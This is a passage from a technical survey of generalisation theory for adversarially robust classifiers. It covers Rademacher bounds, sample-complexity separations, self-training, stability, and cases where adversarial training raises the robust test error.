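The exact formulas for linear classifiers require a known input distribution. Learning theory also gives bounds on the robust generalisation gap that hold for any distribution, if the training examples are independent draws from it. The excess-error inequality depends on such a bound because it involves the largest gap over all parameter values the learner considers. Uniform convergence means this largest gap shrinks to zero as n grows.

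### Rademacher complexity

A learner who chooses a model after seeing the examples can badly underestimate the model's expected loss. The size of the underestimate depends on the flexibility of the model class, which Rademacher complexity measures by how well the class can match random noise.

Toss a fair coin for each training example z_i = (x_i, y_i), and let σ_i be +1 or −1 accordingly. For a class G of functions g, the complexity is

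Rad(G) = E_σ [ max over g in G of (1/n) Σ_i σ_i g(z_i) ].

If G contains a single function, the signs cancel on average, so the complexity is zero. If G can produce every pattern of zeros and ones on the n examples, some g equals 1 on exactly the examples where the coin gave +1, so the complexity is 1/2.

To see what coin tosses have to do with test error, imagine a second sample of n examples, whose average loss stands in for the expected loss. Both samples come from the same distribution, so exchanging the ith example of one with the ith example of the other makes no statistical difference. Each exchange reverses the sign of one term in the difference between the two averages. Random signs therefore leave the expected largest difference unchanged, and each sample contributes at most one Rademacher complexity to it. For losses between 0 and 1, this leads to the following bound, which holds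 for every g in G at once with probability at least 1 − δ:

expected value of g ≤ training average of g + 2 Rad(G) + 3√( log(2/δ) / (2n) ).

With 50,000 examples and δ = 0.05, the last term is 0.018. If the class can produce every pattern of zeros and ones, the middle term is 1 and the bound is useless.

The theorem allows g to be any bounded function of a clean pair, and the robust loss is such a function. *Rademacher Complexity for Adversarially Robust Generalization* (Yin, Ramchandran and Bartlett, 2018) therefore applies the theorem with each example's loss replaced by its worst-case loss. Khim and Loh independently did the same at about the same time. The complexity of the resulting class is called the adversarial Rademacher complexity.

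With two classes, it is easier to work with margins. The ρ-margin loss is never smaller than the zero–one loss and changes by at most 1/ρ per unit of margin, so

robust error ≤ (share of training examples with worst-case margin below ρ) + (2/ρ) · Rad(worst-case margins) + 3√( log(2/δ) / (2n) ).

### The extra term for linear classifiers

A linear classifier's worst-case margin is y w·x − ε‖w‖\*, where ‖w‖\* is the dual norm of the weights. Write u for the average of σ_i y_i x_i over the training set and v for the average of the σ_i. The adversarial complexity is then

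E_σ [ max over w of ( w·u − εv‖w‖\* ) ].

The maximum of a sum is at most the sum of the maxima. The first part, w·u, gives the ordinary complexity of the class. The second part is largest at w = 0 when v is positive, and at the weights with the largest dual norm K when v is negative. Since v is equally likely to have either sign, the second part averages εK·E|v|/2, and E|v| is at most 1/√n. Hence

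adversarial complexity ≤ ordinary complexity + εK/(2√n).

This bound is tight to within a factor of two. Reversing all the coins or replacing w by −w leaves the expectation unchanged, and averaging the original expression with a reversed version cancels one of its two parts. The adversarial complexity is therefore at least as large as either part alone, and so at least half their sum.

Yin and colleagues proved upper and lower bounds of this kind for ℓ∞ perturbations. Awasthi, Frank and Mohri (2020), in *Adversarial Learning Guarantees for Linear Hypotheses and Neural Networks*, extended them to every ℓr perturbation norm and obtained the factor of 1/2. If the class limits the ℓp norm of the weights to W, then K is W times the larger of 1 and d^(1 − 1/r − 1/p). K does not depend on the dimension d when 1/r + 1/p is at least 1. For ℓ∞ perturbations, this requires p = 1.

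CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images with d = 3,072 numbers each. For ℓ∞ perturbations, the extra term is as follows.

| Class | Largest ℓ1 norm | Extra term | Extra term at ε = 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ‖w‖2 ≤ W | 55.4 W | 0.124 εW | 0.0039 W |
| ‖w‖1 ≤ W | W | 0.0022 εW | 0.00007 W |

The two extra terms differ by a factor of √d, about 55, but the classes contain different classifiers. If a classifier's weights are all the same size and have ℓ2 norm W, their ℓ1 norm is 55.4 W. An ℓ1 class needs a limit about 55 times larger to include that classifier, which cancels the advantage of limiting the ℓ1 norm. Limiting the ℓ1 norm helps when a classifier that relies on few inputs can classify accurately.

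The extra term can also be small compared with the ordinary one. If pixel values run from 0 to 1 with a root mean square of 0.5, an image has length 27.7 and the ordinary complexity of the ℓ2 class is about 0.124 W. The adversary adds only 3% to this. It has a larger effect on the training term of the bound, because it lowers the margins by up to 1.74 W, so fewer examples have a worst-case margin above ρ. If a classifier still reached worst-case margins of ρ = 2W, the bound would limit its gap to about 15 percentage points, which is informative.

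Yin and colleagues tested how dimension affects the gap, using linear classifiers trained on 1,000 MNIST digits. They shrank the images from 28 × 28 pixels to 14 × 14 and enlarged them to 56 × 56, rescaling the brightness so that each image kept its Euclidean length. With this rescaling, the ordinary term in the bound stays fixed while the extra term grows with √d. The measured gap also grew with the number of pixels, and it fell as they strengthened an ℓ1 penalty. A smaller gap doesn't guarantee a lower test error, since a penalty strong enough to set all the weights to zero removes the gap but leaves a classifier that ignores the image.

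Vilucchio and colleagues proved a similar bound for more general regularisers. They say that such bounds might not be tight but are useful qualitatively.

### Neural networks

Networks have no simple formula for the worst-case margin. For networks under ℓ∞ attack, Yin and colleagues proved that the adversarial complexity is at least a constant times

s( ‖X‖_F/n + ε√(d/n) ),

where ‖X‖_F is the square root of the sum of all squared training inputs, and s limits the product of the layers' spectral norms (the most that each layer can stretch a vector). Without an adversary, there are upper bounds that depend on the dimension only logarithmically. But this lower bound concerns the most flexible functions in the class, and training may never reach them.

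To derive an upper bound, Yin and colleagues replaced the robust loss of a network with one hidden layer with a larger substitute loss that is efficient to compute. If the ℓ1 norm of the first layer is bounded, the resulting bound has no explicit dimension factor. *Adversarial Rademacher Complexity of Deep Neural Networks* (2022) correctly objects that the complexity of a substitute loss cannot bound the robust generalisation gap, but the theorem still limits the robust test error if the substitute loss is small on the training set.

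Awasthi and colleagues bounded the original quantity directly. Take ℓ∞ perturbations, k hidden ReLU units, first-layer weights with ℓ1 norm at most W per unit, and output weights with ℓ1 norm at most Λ. Then the adversarial complexity is at most

( WΛ( max_i ‖x_i‖∞ + ε ) / √n ) · ( 1 + √( d(k + 1) log 36 ) ).

With pixel values between 0 and 1, the network's output cannot exceed WΛ, so there is no reason to set ρ higher than that. Even at ρ = WΛ, the bound on the robust gap is at least 9.7 for a network with 100 hidden units trained on CIFAR-10. This bound is uninformative because an error rate can't exceed 1. Bringing it below 1 would require about 4.7 million training images.

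A second bound by Awasthi and colleagues replaces the factor involving d with counts of the activation patterns that the perturbed training inputs produce. Under certain assumptions, they bound the number of patterns by k raised to a power of order 1/ε², which is of order 100 when ε = 0.1.

*Adversarial Rademacher Complexity of Deep Neural Networks* reports that improved training methods reach robust accuracy of around 80% on training data and 60% on test data, a gap of about 20 percentage points. These bounds are far too loose to predict that gap, but in practice they are useful for choosing which norm to control. Yin and colleagues found that an ℓ1 penalty also reduced the robust gap of a four-layer network on MNIST, as measured by PGD.

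### A task in which robustness needs more examples

A better proof might remove the dimension factor from a loose upper bound, so such a bound doesn't show that robust learning is hard. In *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) therefore looked for a task in which every learning algorithm needs more examples to be robust.

Their Gaussian model generalises the 101-coordinate example to x = yθ + σz, with d coordinates and noise of standard deviation σ. The vector θ has length about √d, so a typical coordinate is about 1, and σ is a small constant times d^(1/4). The learner averages y_i x_i over the n examples and uses this average as the weight vector ŵ.

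On an unaltered input, the margin averages about d and has standard deviation σ‖ŵ‖2. With one example, ‖ŵ‖2 is about σ√d, so the standard deviation is about σ²√d, which is a small constant times d, so one example is enough for a standard error below 1% in any dimension.

An ℓ∞ adversary lowers the margin by ε‖ŵ‖1. If the coordinates of θ are normally distributed, this reduction is about 0.8 εd√(1 + σ²/n). The noise in ŵ mostly cancels when the classifier computes its weighted sum on an unperturbed input, but the adversary can exploit all of it because the ℓ1 norm adds absolute values. To keep the reduction below d, the learner needs n at least of order ε²σ², which is of order ε²√d. The following errors are for d = 10,000, σ = 6 and ε = 0.5.

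| Labelled examples | Standard error | Robust error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.3% | nearly 100% |
| 5 | practically 0 | 80% |
| 10 | practically 0 | 13% |
| 20 | practically 0 | 0.05% |

Schmidt and colleagues proved that no other algorithm can avoid this growth, apart from a logarithmic factor. Suppose each coordinate of θ is drawn from a standard normal distribution. The best guess for θ from the training set is a vector m whose coordinates have variance n/(σ² + n). Given the training set, new positive inputs are normally distributed around m and new negative inputs around −m, with the same spread. If no coordinate of m exceeds ε in absolute value, the adversary can subtract m from positive inputs and add it to negative ones. Both classes then have the same distribution around zero, so every classifier has an expected error of 1/2.

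The largest of d coordinates is about √(2 log d) times the typical one, so this attack works while n is below a constant times ε²√d/log d. Because of the logarithm, with σ = 0.6·d^(1/4) and ε = 0.5, the argument rules out learning from even one example only when d exceeds roughly 60,000. The attack uses a single perturbation per class that doesn't depend on the classifier, so it fools every model trained on those data.

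The result depends on the distribution. Schmidt and colleagues also studied inputs whose coordinates are all +1 or −1, each matching the class pattern slightly more than half the time. Linear classifiers again need many examples to be robust. But rounding every coordinate to the nearer of +1 and −1 removes any perturbation smaller than 1, and a classifier that does this first can learn from a single example.

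On MNIST, where digits are nearly black and white, adding a thresholding layer to the network greatly reduced the number of examples it needed for robustness. The same layer made no significant difference on CIFAR-10. On a dataset of house numbers with more than 600,000 training images, standard accuracy levelled off well before robust accuracy did.

*Improving Adversarial Robustness via Unlabeled Out-of-Domain Data* (2020) proves the same kind of separation for a broader family of Gaussian models.

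### Unlabelled inputs

Carmon, Raghunathan and colleagues showed in *Unlabeled Data Improves Adversarial Robustness* (2019) that the extra examples in the Gaussian model do not need labels, because self-training is enough. The learner fits a classifier to the few labelled examples, uses it to label many unlabelled inputs, and fits the final classifier to these newly labelled inputs.

In the numerical example, the classifier fitted to one labelled example is right on 99.7% of new inputs, so averaging 20 unlabelled inputs, each multiplied by the label it assigns, gives almost the same weight vector as 20 labelled examples would. *Are Labels Required for Improving Adversarial Robustness?* (2019) proves that the number of unlabelled inputs needed matches the number of labelled examples in Schmidt and colleagues' theorem, up to a constant factor. Wang, Ye and colleagues (2026) used the same model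 in *Robust Alignment* to argue that about √d unlabelled points close the gap between standard and robust generalisation.

The reason is more general than the Gaussian model. The boundary error counts only inputs whose prediction changes somewhere in the perturbation set, so

R_bdy(f) ≤ P[ f(x′) ≠ f(x) for some x′ in A(x) ].

This probability doesn't involve the label, so the learner can estimate it from unlabelled inputs and needs labels only for the standard error. *Adversarially Robust Generalization Just Requires More Unlabeled Data* (Zhai, Cai and colleagues, 2019) bases its analysis on this kind of split into accuracy and stability.

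Self-training reduces the number of labels needed but not the total number of inputs. It also depends on an accurate first classifier and unlabelled inputs from a suitable distribution. Experiments on image networks also show gains from extra data.

### When the learner has to leave the class

Another classical measure of flexibility is the VC dimension, the largest number of inputs that a class can label in every possible way. In standard classification with two labels, a finite VC dimension guarantees that minimising the training error also nearly minimises the test error, given enough data. For linear classifiers, this guarantee carries over to perturbed inputs. Yin and colleagues cite a proof by Cullina and colleagues that the adversary does not increase the VC dimension in that case.

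The guarantee can fail completely for other classes. In *VC Classes are Adversarially Robustly Learnable, but Only Improperly*, Montasser, Hanneke and Srebro (2019) constructed a class of VC dimension at most 1 that no proper learner can learn robustly. A proper learner always outputs a member of the class, as adversarial training does.

A simplified version of the construction shows why. It uses 3m inputs, all labelled +1, whose perturbation sets are infinite and do not overlap. For every set B of m of these inputs, the class contains a classifier h_B that outputs −1 at exactly one point in the perturbation set of each input in B, and +1 everywhere else. No two of these classifiers output −1 at the same point.

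Each h_B is robustly wrong on exactly the m inputs in B. The VC dimension is still at most 1, because labelling two points in all four ways would require two classifiers that both output −1 at the first point, and no two classifiers output −1 at the same point.

If B is chosen at random and examples are drawn uniformly from the 2m inputs outside it, h_B has zero robust error. A learner that sees m examples knows that those inputs lie outside B but has no information about which of the others do. Any classifier it outputs is robustly wrong on m inputs. Even if the learner avoids errors on every input it has seen, on average at least m/2 of its errors fall outside B. The expected robust error is therefore at least 1/4, even though the robust training error is zero. Combining such classes for every m gives a single class for which no number of examples is enough to guarantee a low robust error.

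The task is easy for a learner that may output a predictor outside the class, because it can use the majority vote of any three different members. At most one of them outputs −1 at any given point, so the majority is always +1 and the vote has no robust errors.

Montasser and colleagues proved that some improper learner succeeds for every class of finite VC dimension and every perturbation set. Their method combines classifiers from the class by majority vote, selecting them so that the vote is robustly correct on the training set but depends on only a small part of it, which is why the vote generalises. *Theoretical Foundations of Adversarially Robust Learning* (2023) adds that the number of examples needed is sometimes exponential in the VC dimension.

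The construction relies on classifiers that give wrong answers at isolated points that no training example reveals. It rules out any general guarantee based on VC dimension alone, but it doesn't show that adversarial training of neural networks fails in this way.

### Algorithmic stability

The bounds so far cover every model in a class, including many that training would never produce. Stability bounds cover only the models that a particular algorithm returns. If replacing one training example changes the fitted model's loss on any input by at most β, the expected generalisation gap is at most β.

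We can bound β for stochastic gradient descent by comparing two runs on datasets that differ in one example, using the same random order. Suppose that the loss is convex and smooth in the parameters, and that its gradients have norm at most G. With a small enough learning rate α, a step on a shared example never moves the two parameter vectors further apart. A step on the example that differs can separate them by up to 2αG, but it happens only once in n steps on average. After T steps, the expected distance between them is therefore at most 2αGT/n. The loss changes by at most G per unit of distance, so β, and hence the expected generalisation gap, is at most 2αG²T/n.

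In adversarial training, a step on a shared example can also move the two runs further apart, because the worst perturbation may differ between them. For example, under the earlier loss |θ| = max over δ in [−1, 1] of θδ, runs at θ = 0.01 and θ = −0.01 have gradients +1 and −1. A step with α = 0.1 moves them to −0.09 and 0.09, nine times as far apart.

Suppose that the parameter gradient changes by at most κ per unit of perturbation. Two perturbations in the same ball are at most 2ε apart, so each step can add up to 2ακε to the distance between the runs. The bound on the expected gap becomes

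2αG²T/n + 2αGκεT.

Both terms grow with the number of steps, so the guarantee weakens as training continues. The second term does not shrink as the sample grows, and it exceeds the first whenever κε/G is greater than 1/n, which is only 0.00002 for 50,000 examples. Stopping early or using a smaller learning rate improves the bound, but either may leave a higher training loss.

This derivation requires a convex loss, so it does not cover neural networks. *Does Order Matter* (More, Das and colleagues, 2026) cites more specialised stability analyses, including one for shallow networks with smooth activations. A growing upper bound also doesn't prove that the real gap grows.

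### A limit theorem from optimal transport

A bound limits how large the gap can be, while a central limit theorem describes how an estimate varies from sample to sample. In *Statistical Inference for Adversarial Training* (September 2026), Kim and Kwon proved central limit theorems for an idealised form of adversarial training. The learner may use any classifier, including one that assigns probabilities to the classes, and the loss is 1 minus the probability of the right class.

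The adversary in their model incurs a penalty for moving an input, such as (distance/ε)^p with p above 1, rather than being limited to a fixed radius. As p increases, the penalty tends to zero inside the ball of radius ε and to infinity outside it. Optimal transport, the theory of moving one distribution onto another with the smallest total penalty, then gives a formula for the best result the learner can achieve.

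Kim and Kwon use a soft penalty for moving points because, under a hard limit, a tiny change in the data can make the lowest achievable robust error jump. Suppose there are three equally likely classes, each at a single point: (0, 1), (1, 0) and (−1, 0). Distance is the sum of the absolute coordinate differences, and the adversary may move a point by up to 1. It can then move all three points to the origin, so no classifier has a robust error below 2/3. If the third point is slightly further left, the adversary can no longer make it coincide with either of the others, and the lowest robust error falls to 1/3.

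Let V_n be the lowest robust risk, after subtracting the adversary's costs, that any classifier achieves on n training examples. Under the soft cost and a uniqueness condition, Kim and Kwon proved that √n(V_n − E[V_n]) approaches a normal distribution with mean zero. They also proved that the uniqueness condition holds for two classes with probability densities on connected regions, except in the degenerate case where the optimal attack makes the classes indistinguishable.

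The theorem describes how V_n varies around its average. That average is below the lowest risk on the whole population, because V_n is a minimum fitted to the sample. A second theorem removes this bias by adding random noise to the inputs, but its result applies to the population with noise added.

Kim and Kwon also bounded the excess robust risk of the classifier fitted to the sample. In three or more dimensions, the bound is proportional to n^(−1/d). For images with d = 3,072 and n = 50,000, this factor is 0.996, so the bound is vacuous. If the data occupy a region of lower effective dimension k, the exponent becomes about −1/k, but at k = 20, halving the bound still requires about a million times as much data. The rate is slow because the bound allows any classifier, whereas the bounds for linear classifiers shrink at the rate 1/√n because they restrict the class.

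### The law of robustness

The remaining result relates the robust gap to the smoothness of the model. A function f has Lipschitz constant L if |f(x) − f(x′)| is at most L times the distance between x and x′. In 2021, Bubeck and Sellke proved that, under an assumption on the input distribution, a model needs many more than nd parameters to fit noisy training labels and still have a moderate Lipschitz constant (the "law of robustness"). For CIFAR-10, nd is about 154 million. Wu and colleagues later showed that for general distributions on a bounded region, L must grow at least in proportion to n^(1/d).

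Bubeck and Sellke left open how their law relates to robust generalisation, and More and colleagues took up this question in February 2026. They considered regression with squared loss, label noise of variance σ² and ℓ2 perturbations. Let R̂_std be the mean squared error on unaltered training examples. A perturbation of size ε changes the prediction by at most Lε, so the robust training error is at most (√R̂_std + Lε)². The robust test error cannot be below σ². Therefore

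robust generalisation gap ≥ σ² − (√R̂_std + Lε)².

For example, suppose σ² = 0.25, the training error is 0.04, L = 2 and ε = 0.1. The robust training error is then at most (0.2 + 0.2)² = 0.16, and the gap is at least 0.25 − 0.16 = 0.09. So a smooth model that fits noise can have a low robust training error, but its robust test error will be higher.

The Rademacher bound is an upper bound on the same gap. For functions with Lipschitz constant L on a bounded region, the complexity of the robust loss shrinks like L·n^(−1/d). A model can therefore overfit by a fixed amount only if L grows at least as fast as n^(1/d), which is the rate Wu and colleagues found and More and colleagues recovered. For images of CIFAR-10 size, n^(1/d) is 1.004, so this version of the law barely constrains L in practice.

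More and colleagues then restricted the analysis to functions with a low robust loss, which are closer to what training produces. The resulting lower bound on L depends on the perturbation radius ε and levels off at order 1/ε as n grows. They interpret this as a change in the law itself, but the same functions also satisfy the bound with ε set to zero, which still grows like n^(1/d). The levelling off therefore reflects a limit of the proof and does not show that smoother models can fit the noise.

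## When adversarial training raises the robust test error

Adversarial training usually lowers the robust error and raises the standard error. *Adversarial Training Can Hurt Generalization* (2019) attributes the rise in standard error to a shortage of data. It gives a learning problem with a convex loss in which a single predictor minimises both errors, but adversarial training on a finite sample raises the standard error.

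Clarysse and colleagues found that adversarial training can raise the robust error when there are few training examples and the perturbations target the feature that distinguishes the classes. This can happen even if the training radius equals the test radius and the learner finds the worst perturbation exactly.

### Why the fitted classifier relies more on noise

In their model, the label y is +1 or −1 with equal probability. The first coordinate of the input is the signal and equals yr/2, so the classes are a distance r apart. The other d − 1 coordinates are independent normal noise with standard deviation σ. The true classifier takes the sign of the first coordinate and classifies every input correctly. The adversary may change only the first coordinate, by less than r/2, so it cannot push an input across the true boundary.

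Clarysse and colleagues call such perturbations "directed". The worst perturbation for any accurate model closely resembles the worst one for the true classifier, because it removes information about the class.

Suppose that n is less than d − 1. Many linear classifiers then separate the training set, and gradient descent on the logistic loss converges in direction to the one with the largest margin. Write a weight vector of length 1 as (a, bv), where a is the weight on the signal and v is a unit vector over the noise coordinates. The worst perturbation moves every training point towards the boundary by ε_train, so the smallest worst-case margin on the training set is

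a(r/2 − ε_train) + b · min over i of y_i v·x̃_i,

where x̃_i is the noise part of example i. The best v is the max-margin classifier for the noise coordinates alone. Call its margin γ. With so few examples, some direction in the noise separates the two classes by chance, so γ is positive. Maximising a(r/2 − ε_train) + bγ over weights of length 1 gives

(a, b) proportional to (r/2 − ε_train, γ).

A larger training radius makes the signal less useful for separating the training set but leaves the noise as useful as before. The fitted classifier therefore relies less on the signal. On a new input, the signal contributes a(r/2 − ε_test) to the worst-case margin, and the noise contributes bσ times a standard normal variable. Hence

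R_rob = Φ( −(r/2 − ε_train)(r/2 − ε_test) / (σγ) ),

which rises steadily with the training radius.

For example, let r = 12, σ = 1, d = 1,000 and n = 50, and let the test radius be 4.5. The noise margin γ is about √((d − 1)/n) ≈ 4.47. The second column below gives the smallest training margin under perturbations of radius 4.5, for weights of length 1.

| Classifier | Worst-case training margin | Standard error | Boundary error | Robust error |
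|---|---|---|---|---|
| true classifier | 1.50 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| standard training | 3.87 | practically 0 | 2.2% | 2.2% |
| training radius 1.5 | 4.21 | practically 0 | 6.6% | 6.6% |
| training radius 3 | 4.55 | practically 0 | 15.7% | 15.7% |
| training radius 4.5 | 4.71 | 2.2% | 28.5% | 30.7% |

γ varies between training sets, but it lies between 3.1 and 5.9 with 95% probability according to Clarysse and colleagues' bounds. For γ in this range, the robust error is between 0.2% and 6% after standard training, and between 23% and 35% after training at radius 4.5.

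In the table, the classifiers with larger worst-case training margins have higher robust test errors. The plug-in argument for minimising the worst-case training loss holds only if the robust generalisation gap is small, and here it is 31 percentage points. Every classifier in the table has zero robust training error, so that error does not distinguish the true classifier from the others. Maximising the margin then favours the classifier that best exploits accidental patterns in the noise.

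Adversarial training can raise the robust error even when it lowers the boundary error. With a class separation of 6 and a test radius of 2.5, training at radius 2.5 lowers the boundary error from about 35% to 11% but raises the standard error from 2% to 37%. The robust error is the sum of the two, so it rises from 37% to 48%.

Adversarial training never beats standard training in this model, but the damage is smaller with very few examples, because standard training then also fails. With 5 examples instead of 50, the formula gives robust errors of about 26% after standard training and 44% after adversarial training. The damage disappears with many more examples. Random points with random labels stop being linearly separable once there are about twice as many points as coordinates. So beyond about 2,000 examples, the noise coordinates no longer separate the training set, and both kinds of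 training converge to the true classifier.

The theorem also covers small ℓ1 perturbations. An ℓ1 adversary does the most damage by using its whole budget on the coordinate with the largest weight, which is the signal. An ℓ2 adversary does not have this effect, because it leaves the max-margin direction unchanged.

### Masks, lighting and motion blur

Clarysse and colleagues then looked for image perturbations that hide part of an object while leaving it recognisable. On CIFAR-10, their adversary blackens a 2 × 2 pixel square anywhere in the image. They trained four networks on 500 images, 50 from each class. Each entry below gives the error after standard training and then after adversarial training. The boundary error is the difference between the other two errors.

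| Network | Standard error | Boundary error | Robust error |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet34 | 44%, 52% | 20%, 14% | 64%, 66% |
| ResNet50 | 45%, 53% | 17%, 15% | 62%, 68% |
| VGG11 | 40%, 48% | 15%, 15% | 55%, 63% |
| VGG16 | 41%, 50% | 19%, 15% | 60%, 65% |

In every network, the standard error rose by more than the boundary error fell. The difference for ResNet34 is only two points, which is weak evidence by itself, but the direction is the same in all four networks. The two kinds of training also differed in weight decay, a penalty on large weights, which the researchers tuned separately for each to minimise robust error on held-out images. With larger subsets of CIFAR-10, adversarial training gave the lower robust error.

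During training, the learner tried only the few mask positions that looked most harmful from the gradient. Trying more positions made the inner search more accurate but raised the robust error further. A more accurate search finds masks that hide more of the object, which leaves a small training set with even less information about the class. In FGSM training, by contrast, a weak search left the network defenceless.

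The second set of experiments used Waterbirds, a dataset of birds pasted onto unrelated backgrounds, where the task is to tell water birds from land birds. The networks had already learned general image features from ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs. In the lighting attack, the adversary brightens or darkens the bird by up to 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1, without changing the background. With 20 training images, the robust error rose as the training radius grew. Adversarial training did worse than standard training up to about 200 training images and better beyond that.

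For motion blur applied to the bird, Clarysse and colleagues found that adversarial training hurt with 20 images and helped with 50. The sample size at which it starts to help therefore depends heavily on the attack. Standard training had a standard error below 10% even at the smallest sample sizes in these comparisons, so the networks had learned the task.

Stopping training when the robust error on held-out images was lowest reduced this increase in robust error but did not eliminate it. With 20 images and the lighting attack, early-stopped adversarial training had an average robust error of 33.5%, compared with 29.1% for early-stopped standard training.

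The same researchers also trained and tested Waterbirds networks with ordinary ℓ2 balls of radius 0.2 and ℓ∞ balls of radius 2/255. Adversarial training lowered the robust error even with very few images, although it raised the standard error. Under the ℓ∞ attack, standard training had a robust error of 100%. In these experiments, therefore, adversarial training raised the robust error only when the sample was small and the perturbations targeted the object.

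### Exact fit without label noise

All the trained classifiers in the linear model fit the training set perfectly. The training labels contain no errors, so the usual objection to such interpolation, that it reproduces label errors, does not apply. Even so, Donhauser, Ţifrea and colleagues (2021) proved in *Interpolation can hurt robust generalization even when there is no noise* that avoiding an exact fit can lower the robust error.

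Their regression result concerns ridge regression on unaltered inputs. The inputs are standard normal and the labels are exactly θ*·x, where θ* has length 1. The adversary may use only ℓ2 perturbations orthogonal to θ*, as in the consistent robust error for classifiers. Let E∥ be the squared error of the fitted coefficients along θ*, and E⊥ the squared length of their component orthogonal to θ*. The standard error is E∥ + E⊥, and the robust error is

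R_rob = E∥ + (1 + ε²)E⊥ + ε√( 8E⊥(E∥ + E⊥)/π ).

The adversary can exploit only the orthogonal part. With four coefficients per training example and ε = 0.4, their formulas give the following errors in high dimensions.

| Ridge penalty | E∥ | E⊥ | Standard error | Robust error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| zero (interpolator) | 0.56 | 0.19 | 0.75 | 1.02 |
| 1 | 0.65 | 0.11 | 0.77 | 0.97 |
| 3 | 0.75 | 0.06 | 0.81 | 0.96 |
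| infinite (always predicts zero) | 1.00 | 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The interpolator has the lowest standard error but does slightly worse under attack than always predicting zero. A moderate penalty quickly shrinks the part orthogonal to θ* and loses less accuracy along θ*.

In this case, the plug-in argument fails at its first step, because the training loss leaves out the adversary. Including it does not always help. By the threshold that Ribeiro and colleagues found, ordinary ℓ2 adversarial training prevents interpolation in regression only when the radius is large enough. Donhauser and colleagues make the claim without this condition. With 1,000 examples and 4,000 coefficients, the threshold here is typically about 0.5, so adversarial training at the test radius of 0.4 would return exactly the interpolator in the first row.

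Their classification result does use adversarial training. The label is the sign of a single coordinate, and the learner minimises the robust logistic loss under ℓ∞ perturbations, with or without a ridge penalty. In simulations with 1,000 examples, 8,000 coordinates and ε = 0.1, reducing the penalty far below the level at which robust training accuracy reached 100% substantially raised both test errors. Running gradient descent for too long without a penalty had the same effect, which resembles the robust overfitting seen in neural networks.

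Perturbations of 0.1 push about 8% of the training inputs across the true boundary, which has the same effect as label noise. To test whether this noise causes the overfitting, Donhauser and colleagues repeated the experiment with training perturbations that never cross the boundary. The overfitting remained, and their exact asymptotic formulas also predict it.

Donhauser and colleagues' explanation, a conjecture supported by simulations, is based on which margins training increases. With a strong penalty, the weights stay small and the logistic loss is nearly linear, so training mainly increases the average worst-case margin. This favours classifiers that use few coordinates, as the true one does. With a vanishing penalty, training increases the smallest margin instead. In high dimensions the training inputs are nearly orthogonal, so raising the margin of every example requires weight on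 many coordinates, and an ℓ∞ adversary can exploit all of them.

One odd consequence is that wrong training labels can reduce the robust error of unpenalised training. This happened when the researchers flipped enough labels that no classifier could fit them all. They don't recommend adding wrong labels, because a well-chosen ridge penalty gave a lower robust error than flipping labels did.

The assumption that the generalisation gap is small also fails for these classifiers. The worst-case training loss can approach zero, but the resulting classifier has a higher robust test error than one with a larger training loss.

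### More parameters than examples

In a linear model, adding parameters also means adding input coordinates, so it is hard to tell which of the two affects robustness. Hassani and Javanmard (2022), in *The curse of overparametrization in adversarial training*, separated them with random-features regression. The model is a two-layer network with N hidden units. The first layer keeps its random initial weights, and training adjusts only the N second-layer weights. The inputs x are standard normal, and the labels are β·x plus noise of variance τ², where β has length 1. Adversarial training uses ℓ2 perturbations with the same radius as at test time.

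They found the exact limit of the robust error as N, n and the input dimension d grow in proportion. The proof first shows that the nonlinear random features behave like Gaussian features with the same correlations, then applies the extension of Gordon's theorem used for linear classifiers. Simulations with d = 100 and n = 300 agreed closely with the result.

With three examples per input coordinate, the effect of adding hidden units depended on the radius:

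- With almost no adversary, the error peaked at N = n and was lowest for infinitely many units.
- With noiseless labels and a radius up to 0.5, the robust error was lowest at a finite N above n and rose as N increased further.
- With a radius of 1 or more, the robust error rose to a peak at some N above n and then fell, but it always stayed above 1 + τ².

A model that predicts zero for every input has error 1 + τ². The learner could have chosen that model by setting all N weights to zero, so the model fitted by adversarial training must have a worst-case training loss at least as low. Yet the fitted model does worse on new data. By the excess-loss inequality, this is possible only if the robust generalisation gap is large somewhere in the class.

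This result is less damaging than it sounds. A perturbation of length 1 along β moves the true prediction by a standard deviation, so no predictor can do very well. For linear predictors with τ² = 0.5, zero coefficients are optimal once the radius reaches about 1.02, by the formula in the section on linear regression. Near that radius, a learner can improve very little on predicting zero, and overfitting can make it do much worse.

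The results for weaker adversaries are more relevant in practice. At a radius of 0.1, with 100 or 1,000 examples per input coordinate, the robust error could rise over the whole range of N. Even with more examples, larger models could therefore have a higher robust error when N grew along with n. Hassani and Javanmard compare only adversarially trained models of different sizes, so their results are evidence against very wide models of this kind but do not show that standard training would be more robust.

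Bubeck and Sellke's law of robustness is that smooth interpolation requires many parameters. Hassani and Javanmard argue that this is consistent with their result because a robust model need not interpolate the training data. A smaller model can leave some training error, and its predictions can change less under attack.

### When more data makes things worse

Min, Chen and Karbasi (2020), in *The Curious Case of Adversarially Robust Models*, showed that the test error of adversarially trained models can increase as the training set grows. They measured this error on unperturbed inputs, so their results concern the standard error, not the robust error.

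Their simplest model has a single input coordinate x with mean yμ and normal noise. The loss is −ywx, and the weight w may not exceed W in absolute value. Let u be the average of y_i x_i over the training set. Adversarial training maximises wu − ε|w|. If |u| exceeds ε, the solution is W or −W, whichever has the same sign as u. Otherwise, it is zero. As data accumulate, u approaches μ, so if ε is larger than μ, training eventually sets w to zero and the model's output no longer depends on x.

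With μ = 1, noise of standard deviation 2, W = 1 and ε = 1.5, the average losses are as follows.

| Training examples | Loss on unaltered inputs | Loss on perturbed inputs |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | −0.32 | 0.28 |
| 25 | −0.11 | 0.05 |
| 100 | −0.01 | 0.003 |

The extra data move the learner's weight closer to zero, which is the best weight for perturbed inputs, and further from the best weight for unaltered inputs. These models were trained with a large perturbation radius and tested with a radius of zero, which violates the assumption that the training and test perturbation sets match.

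Min and colleagues also describe a middle range of radii, just below μ, in which the standard loss falls, rises and falls again as n grows. Their proof uses a formula that gives a nonzero weight when |u| is below ε, although the minimiser there is zero. With the correct weight, the standard loss in this model falls with every added example whenever ε is below μ. In their simulations with zero–one loss and a mean and standard deviation of 1, however, the standard error of a threshold classifier did rise and then fall for radii between 0.7 and 1.

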